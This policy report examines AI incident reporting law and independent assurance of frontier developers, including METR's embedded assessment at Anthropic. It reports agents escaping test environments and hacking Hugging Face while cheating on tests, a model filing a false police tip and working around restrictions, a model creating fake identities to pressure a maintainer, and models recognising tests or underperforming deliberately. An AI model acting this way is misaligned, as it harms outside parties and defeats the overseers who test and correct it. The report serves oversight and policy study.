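A developer has to know in advance which events it must report, how quickly and to whom. Its quarterly reports describe risks that it has already assessed, but officials may need to know within hours if one of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) breaks into another company's network.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's definitions are the usual starting point. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. Violations of human rights and breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights also count. Harm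 to property includes financial loss and damage to a company's reputation.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards include near misses, events that could have led to an incident but did not. When a hospital's model recommends ten times the right dose, the error is an incident if the patient falls ill and a near miss if a pharmacist catches it. A model that often confuses milligrams with micrograms is a hazard even before anyone asks it about a dose.

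In summit texts, a serious incident is roughly any event or near miss grave enough that reporting it should be mandatory. The OECD's "serious AI incident" is narrower, because it requires death, serious injury or comparable damage. The OECD classes a near miss as a hazard, however alarming it is.

*Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website, argues that regulators in different countries need the same reference points before they can work together on incidents. Suppose Japan required developers to report every near miss and Canada required reports only when someone was hurt. A developer might file 200 reports in Japan and three in Canada about the same models in the same year. Someone comparing the totals could wrongly conclude that the models behaved worse in Japan, and Canadian officials would have no category for a near-miss report from Japan.

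The OECD leaves each country to decide how much harm is serious, so a common definition does not settle which incidents must be reported. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws, but governments using the same criteria could still disagree about which incidents require a report.

Slow harms are hard to handle under any of these definitions. If a chatbot slightly worsens the mental health of a million lonely users, no single conversation may look like an incident. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" partly so that small incidents could together count as a serious one. But somebody has to notice the series, and it is unclear when a 15-day deadline would start.

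### The reporting rules

The table compares the main rules for developers of frontier models. New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
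| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual report from 2028 |

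The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things listed in the law, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If an agent disabled a city's hospital booking system for a week at a cost of $300 million, and nobody was demonstrably hurt, the developer would not have to report it as catastrophic harm. In Europe, the developer would probably have to report it as serious harm to property, although it could argue that the disruption was not "irreversible".

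Only one of California's triggers for incident reporting requires no harm: developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The legislators excluded evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. Without that exclusion, developers that test their models thoroughly would file far more reports than careless ones.

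Signatories of the EU Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They send a short initial report, update it until they resolve the problem, and then file a final report. Staged reports suit AI because a developer may know within an hour that an agent has done damage but need weeks to find out why.

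New York changed its rule most in 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, which aligned some key definitions with California's. The legislature's 2025 text had also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Four months before the attack on Hugging Face, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that trigger with the Californian list. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register with the new office.

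The main change in Europe is that the Commission can now fine a developer that fails to report. Illinois has become the third American state with a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Separate state systems could leave each office with only some of the information. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

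The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) starts its 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A New York developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying its formal determination.

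Neither wording helps if the developer isn't monitoring its agents. Suppose an agent does something reportable on 1 July and the developer first reads the logs on 1 September. The developer's report would be due 77 days after the event in California and 65 days after in New York. In both states, 62 of those days pass before the developer detects the event, so a duty to monitor agents would save far more time than a shorter deadline.

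### What summit texts add

The Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, has the most detailed provisions on incidents. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alerts essential and want to build them on existing arrangements for responding to cyberattacks. They also want to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information on serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", in which people lose control of a model.

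Information about incidents could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or directly between developers. Direct contact would be useful when two developers rely on similar test environments. If one discovered that its agents could escape the environment, it could warn the other the same day, whereas a confidential report to an emergency office might never reach the other developer.

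The signatories also included "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many near misses that fall outside the laws. But they only "recognize the value" of aligning and sharing, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline and names no contact point.

Other proposals are shorter. The President of the Republic of Finland and his co-signatories called on governments and regional organisations for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, but did not define such incidents. For the Manchester Compact, Burnham wants developers to be "quick to report incidents", which could mean within 24 hours or within 15 days.

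In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora ask for monitoring and reporting of incidents "that arise after deployment". Read literally, this wording would exclude incidents in which an agent escapes during a test.

The Prime Minister's Office announced the compact together with plans to pass a cyber security bill that would require operators of essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty would fall on the victim, not on the developer whose model carried out the attack. Officials would need reports from both, because a water company may see an intruder in its network without realising that it is an AI agent, while the developer's logs may contain the agent's actions but not their effect on the water supply. The bill does not yet cover government services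 such as the Department for Work and Pensions, though ministers have promised a review.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments and hacked Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on their tests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI published its own account, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation on 26 August. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that by 22 August the company wanted California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed.

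Under the OECD's definitions, the attack was an incident if it cost Hugging Face money or damaged its reputation, as an intrusion of this kind almost certainly would. If the agents had probed the company's systems but failed to get in, the attack would have been a near miss.

California law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss came to light, which rules out three of the four reporting triggers. The fourth, deception, comes closest to applying. It excludes evaluations designed to make agents deceive their developer, but that exclusion might not apply to agents cheating on a test that was not designed for this purpose. Officials would also have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*,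 reports that the law did not cover the attack and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener in 2024. Like New York's original text, it required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that wording. Neither state enacted this trigger. Officials can still read the remaining trigger broadly or narrowly, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

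The case for a mandatory report is strongest under the EU Code, which specifically mentions cyberattacks and gives signatories five days to report. OpenAI has signed it. The harm would still have to count as serious under the AI Act, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

The OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health statistics database, which Albanese disclosed on 23 September, is harder to classify. If the agent reached records of identifiable patients, this was probably a breach of privacy rights and therefore an incident. If it reached only anonymous totals, it was closer to a hazard. In either case, none of the three laws entitled the Australian government to a warning. California officials may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government, but the statute gives other countries no right to see them.

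### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic (2026) disclosed this type of problem on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

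Anthropic's Claude AI submitted a false tip that ended up as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*).

This was a near miss in the OECD's sense. A detective who took a false tip seriously could waste days on it or question an innocent person. Nobody appears to have acted on this tip, so the only harm was a little lost staff time.

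Anthropic had no duty to report the tip under any of the three rules. Nobody died or suffered serious harm, and New York's law was not yet in force. California's duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, may fall below that figure. The legislature only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

The police wanted the developer to tell them what had happened, but none of the three rules requires a developer to notify the organisation its model has harmed. Data protection law offers a precedent. Since 2003 California has required companies to tell residents when someone steals certain personal data about them, whether or not the theft causes further damage. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to notify the owner of any outside system that its agent enters or deceives without permission.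 The Philadelphia police, Hugging Face and the Australian government would all have been entitled to a notice, without anyone having to decide whether the event was catastrophic.

A broad duty to report every near miss to a regulator would be less useful. If a developer ran a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 tried to get around a restriction, there would be ten cases a day, or more than 3,600 a year, too many for officials to investigate. A workable rule might require developers to report promptly when an agent affects an outside system and to submit a monthly count of the attempts that safeguards stopped. A sudden rise in that count would warrant follow-up.

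For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the developer could report only what users or victims told it.

### Whistleblowers

If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when it is discovered, managers have a reason not to look closely, so reporting also depends on employees who speak up. In the Paris Declaration, governments promised confidential channels that would be open to employees "and other relevant stakeholders" who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

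In California, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who labels training data, or a billing engineer who finds alarming logs, would probably have to rely on general employment law.

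Whistleblower protection also depends on what is reported. An employee on Anthropic's safety team who wanted to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip would have struggled to describe it as a catastrophic risk, and a city police force is not among the law's listed recipients. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. Protection is wider in the EU, where the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, including for contractors and former employees.

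### Aviation and cybersecurity

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early towards Washington's Dulles airport because of an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

The United States responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before publishing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration had first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots did not trust a regulator that could suspend their licences. The agency now generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though accidents and crimes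 do not qualify.

Confidentiality in the AI laws covers only part of this arrangement. Developers' reports are kept from the public, but California's emergency office may share them with other officials, and the law does not waive penalties for developers that report their own mistakes. Lawyers who are unsure whether an event must be reported therefore have some reason to advise silence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes between regulators and non-regulatory agencies as recipients and considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Under such a division, the AI Office could receive mandatory reports while a body without power to punish, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, collected reports of near misses.

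Cybersecurity provides a rare measurement of how many incidents go unreported. For about seven months until January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see its victims. Only about 20% of them had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director. Companies hit by ransomware have many reasons to keep quiet, including worried customers and possible lawsuits. AI developers have similar reasons, so a year without reports to the Californian office would be poor evidence that no incidents had occurred.

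The comparison with aviation fails in several respects, including anonymity. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an anonymous notice described a leading model breaking out of a cyber evaluation in July, anyone in the industry could guess the developer. Removing enough detail to prevent this might also remove what others could learn from the incident.

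A plane crash is also impossible to overlook, and investigators can recover the flight recorders. When an AI agent misbehaves, the only evidence may be in logs that the developer owns and might delete after 30 days, so AI reporting rules need to require developers to keep records. Aircraft types stay in service for decades, which gives investigators time to collect reports and fix a recurring fault, but developers replace AI models within months. By the time New York officials publish their first annual report in 2028, most of the models it covers will probably be out of use, and the lessons that still apply will mostly concern how developers test and contain their agents.

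## Independent assurance

After an incident, officials and victims mostly have to rely on the developer's own account. The developer also reports its own test results and whether it followed its own safety framework, though it has the most to lose from bad news. In third-party assurance, a body independent of the developer does the checking and states a conclusion that others can rely on. The main texts on AI safety from the autumn of 2026 all support it, but few specify what the checker should examine, and a good result can mean very different things.

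### Four kinds of check

Suppose a developer claims that a filter stops its model from helping with 99% of requests to attack computer networks, and promises in its safety framework to test the filter before every release.

Four independent assessors can reach different findings about the same AI developer's filter and all be right, because they examine different things or use different methods. For example, an evaluator sends 10,000 prohibited requests that the filter is meant to block, 300 get through, and she reports that it blocked 97%. An auditor asks for the company's records of its last four releases and finds that staff tested the filter before only three of them. A certification body confirms that the company has a written procedure for testing filters and issues a certificate. A government institute tries attack methods that it learned about from intelligence agencies and gets past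 the filter in two days.

| Kind | What it examines | Criteria | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a model can do or tends to do | The tasks and scoring of the test | This version did this, under these conditions |
| Audit | A company's practices and claims | A law, a standard or the company's own framework | The company did, or did not do, what the criteria require |
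| Certification | Evidence from an audit or a test | A published standard | The company or product met the standard on this date |
| Government testing | Usually a model and its safeguards | The agency's own threat scenarios, some of them secret | A danger exists, or the testers did not find one |

Certification often supports the narrowest conclusion of these forms of assurance, although it sounds like the strongest. Anthropic obtained a certificate for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. The certificate covers how the company organises its work on risk, not how Claude behaves, so Claude's unintended actions on real websites in 2026 did not contradict it.

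Government testers can use secret information about real attackers, but their results do not authorise developers to release a model. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute has changed its name again, and the British institute now refers to it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Some of the best-known outside work falls between evaluation and audit. METR, the Berkeley non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. Most of its early work was testing models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR read unredacted drafts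 and asked for further non-public evidence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, not only for single models.

An auditor would recognise much of this work, but auditors have criteria to apply. Nobody has agreed how much evidence a developer needs before it can call a risk "very low", so the reviewer has to judge that. Reviewers sometimes judge against the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small, and whose questions were too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. METR was criticising the report's argument, and the conclusion could still have been true.

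### What an outside check depends on

Evaluators who can use only the public version of a model cannot tell whether it is unable to write attack code or has a filter that hides the ability, so they need a version without the filter. They also need to read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task, because a model that cheats can get the same score as one that completes the task honestly. If the company already uses a more capable version internally, testing the one on sale will not reveal the greatest danger. Only records and private conversations with staff can show whether the company ran the tests it described.

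Evaluators need enough time as well as good access. If they receive a model only a few days before launch, they can do little testing. The EU Code of Practice gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk they are assessing, since a network security expert probably cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

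Evaluators then have to be free to publish what they find, although some secrecy is harmless. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, writing for METR, stated that none of this affected its conclusions. Readers could therefore discount the gaps if they trusted METR on that point.

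The last condition concerns how evaluators are funded. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units used to measure model usage. Commercial evaluators usually charge the developer.

In September 2026, the heads of several developers called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to have "employee-like access", Rubio-Licht reported. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan were among those who signed. They set five conditions:

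- Evaluators are independent. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
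- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- For the purposes of the evaluation, they have the same access as the developer's own senior staff who assess risk, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work if developers accepted their conditions. That is not a reason to reject the conditions, most of which would make the signatories' own work harder by exposing their methods and disagreements. A more serious worry is that outsiders who spend months in a company's offices may come to see risks as its staff do. Admitting several organisations reduces this danger but does not remove it. The signatories accept that embedding should add to other forms of oversight, including wider access for researchers who are not embedded.

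The British government's roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, focuses on the people who do the checking. It covers the whole market for checking AI, from recruitment software to medical tools, and identifies poor or uneven quality, missing skills and lack of access to information as barriers. The government planned to bring together a group to draft a code of ethics, a list of the skills that assessors need and terms for their access to information, as steps towards professional certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million innovation fund. Starting with assessors makes sense while there are few settled standards against which to accredit their firms. But a registered assessor still cannot check a frontier model if the developer refuses access, and the roadmap does not compel developers to grant it.

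A customer also needs to know how thorough a check was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors proposed grading audits of frontier developers on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which is roughly the best of current practice, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information, examine more of the organisation and rely less on the company's word, and the third goes deeper still. At the fourth, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them, so that states could rely on the results in a treaty.

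Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper levels need techniques that nobody has yet perfected. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. The grades would therefore stop a developer from presenting a cooperative two-week review as proof that it had not deceived the reviewers.

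### What the autumn texts and the EU Code require

A developer that plans to release a frontier model in four weeks and has not arranged an outside test may have to change its plans, depending on what it has signed.

The Paris Call's proviso that independent evaluation be appropriate and proportionate to the risk would let a developer argue that its own tests were enough in a particular case. The signatories did not appoint anyone to challenge that argument.

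In a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders demanded mandatory testing. They addressed the demand to companies, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The wording would also allow a developer to run the test itself and invite outsiders after release. The leaders wanted countries in all regions to have access to trusted evaluation, which would matter to Kenya and Moldova, whose leaders signed the statement.

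The EU Code has the most exact requirements. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is if the signatory can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment, as a smaller version of an existing model might be. The second is if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call, and found no one suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

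The developer in the example would probably be in breach. It could not use the second exception because it had not searched. If it had searched briefly and offered unattractive terms, its position would be better, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the search was genuine. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model and to those with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can then look for dangers missed under the pressure of a launch.

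The newest text is American. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out its four layers from a White House statement:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
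2. An internal team with real authority checks that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses those safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company deals with the issues.

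Banks organise their risk control in much the same way. The design has an advantage over a single test before release because it also covers training. The board committee may be the most useful part. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. A committee that heard directly from those staff would at least have had the chance to act.

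Either testing a model or auditing whether staff had followed procedures would satisfy the third layer, though the two checks reveal different things. A developer could choose whichever it expected to pass. The reported terms also set no criteria for the external reviewer and do not require publication, so a damning report might go no further than the developer's board. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

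The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the proposal.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest embedded check so far took place between August and October 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, which outsiders cannot tell from the models on sale.

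Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects its capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

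METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. The data covered both released and unreleased models. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

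METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's score on this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

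METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The evaluators could still state their main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence withheld, which included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. According to Cotra, Anthropic also redacted the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

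Anthropic explained that the redacted material could help other developers go faster. This is a better reason for redaction than avoiding embarrassment. If the evidence showed in detail how to automate AI research, publishing it would spread the capability that METR was there to measure. But outsiders cannot check that each redaction was necessary for this purpose.

The table compares the assessment with the conditions in the open letter, which appeared when the work was already under way.

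| Condition | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independence | No payment. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work |
| Several evaluators | One organisation |
| Publication with narrow, temporary redactions | METR could disclose that redactions mattered, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Protection from retaliation | METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies |
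| Access like that of senior staff | Wide access to data and staff, but not to everything |

METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed what had happened. This was equivalent to qualifying an audit opinion, which a financial auditor must consider when unable to finish part of the work.

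The report is reliable evidence that competent outsiders spent eleven weeks with internal data and came away believing in a large acceleration. They do not seem to have been looking for one, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The estimate of roughly two deserves less confidence, because benchmark scores are close to the maximum, the alternative analyses differ widely, and nobody knows how well success on tidy tasks carries over to messier work. Readers must take the 80% share almost entirely on METR's judgement, because they see neither the evidence nor most of the reasoning.

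The spread matters for Anthropic's threshold because an acceleration of 1.4 would fall well short of it, while one of 1.9 would almost reach it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

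This second document contains the best argument for giving outsiders access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

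Several changes would let readers rely more on such a report. A second organisation could examine the same evidence and publish whether it agreed. Anthropic could release the redacted passages after a year, when they would be less useful to rivals, or officials could read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full version.

### When a model suspects a test

METR was studying data about models. Evaluators who test a model's behaviour have a further problem, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

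In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model could behave better when it suspects a test, much as an employee follows the hygiene rules when an inspector is in the shop. It could do this without any plan to deceive, simply because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

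Suppose an evaluator runs a model through 1,000 scenarios that offer it a chance to steal a password. The model suspects a test in 960 of them and never steals the password. If it behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, its true rate of theft is very probably below about 3 in 1,000. But if suspicion may have stopped it from stealing, only the other 40 scenarios are evidence about ordinary use, and no thefts in 40 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. If the model kept suspecting tests at the same rate, the evaluator would need about 25,000 scenarios to bring that figure back down to 3 in 1,000.

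That calculation is deliberately pessimistic. A model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it, or may behave well anyway. It may also suspect tests during ordinary work, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. But the evaluator could also be too optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down, so some of the 40 scenarios might not count either. The clean result therefore supports only the conclusion that the model behaved well when it mostly thought somebody might be watching.

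Bad results keep their value. If the model steals the password although it suspects a test, the evaluator has learned something important.

Tests of ability have a related weakness, since a model might deliberately do badly. For GPT-5, METR had another AI system read the model's reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to the checklist, which METR designed for this purpose, made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But the checklist depends on the developer's honesty and the review depends on the model's reasoning being legible, and the evaluator cannot fully control either. The AI Security Institute now finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

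Evaluators can learn more about a model when they have deeper access to it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent suspicion of a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside evaluators would need access to the model's inner workings to repeat that experiment, and few have had it. Evaluators could also study records of real use, where the model would be wrong to classify the situation as a test.

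Making tests more realistic, the more obvious remedy, has its own dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because real attackers have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has said that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities in one of the institute's tests to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

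The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response. It tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and redesigned some of them. It was able to resume most of its work around the start of October. For several weeks, one of the few bodies able to run such tests on frontier models was not running the most important ones. A rule requiring government testing before release would have to specify whether developers must wait during such a pause.

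### Who would do the checking, and who would pay

The assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question. If each of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment had two separate outside teams examine each of four risks twice a year, the work would occupy about 60 people full-time at METR's rate.

Sixty people is a small number for an industry of this size, but each would need to understand frontier models as well as the companies' own researchers do. The developers recruit from the same small group and can pay far more. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team was a minor and properly disclosed conflict of interest, but it also shows how easily an evaluator could lose staff to the companies it examines. Developers may often use the EU Code's exception for those that cannot find an evaluator.

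Hundreds of firms in Britain sell some form of AI assurance. Most check ordinary business systems, and a specialist in recruitment software bias would need long retraining to judge whether a model could escape from a test environment. Developers could help by accepting assessors earlier, so that the assessors learn on less dangerous models, and governments could second staff from their own institutes.

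Follow-up visits would take even more of the assessors' time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

Donations cannot easily fund such work at every frontier developer, year after year. The usual alternative is for the developer to pay, an arrangement with a long history of problems in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. An auditor who challenged Enron's managers would have risked both fees. Enron collapsed the next year, and its accounts turned out to have hidden enormous debts.

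In 2002, American law barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditors, and created a public board to inspect their work. The open letter's ban on other significant business between evaluator and developer resembles the consulting rule. The third and fourth layers of the Joint Commitment resemble the hiring rule, but nobody inspects the AI evaluators.

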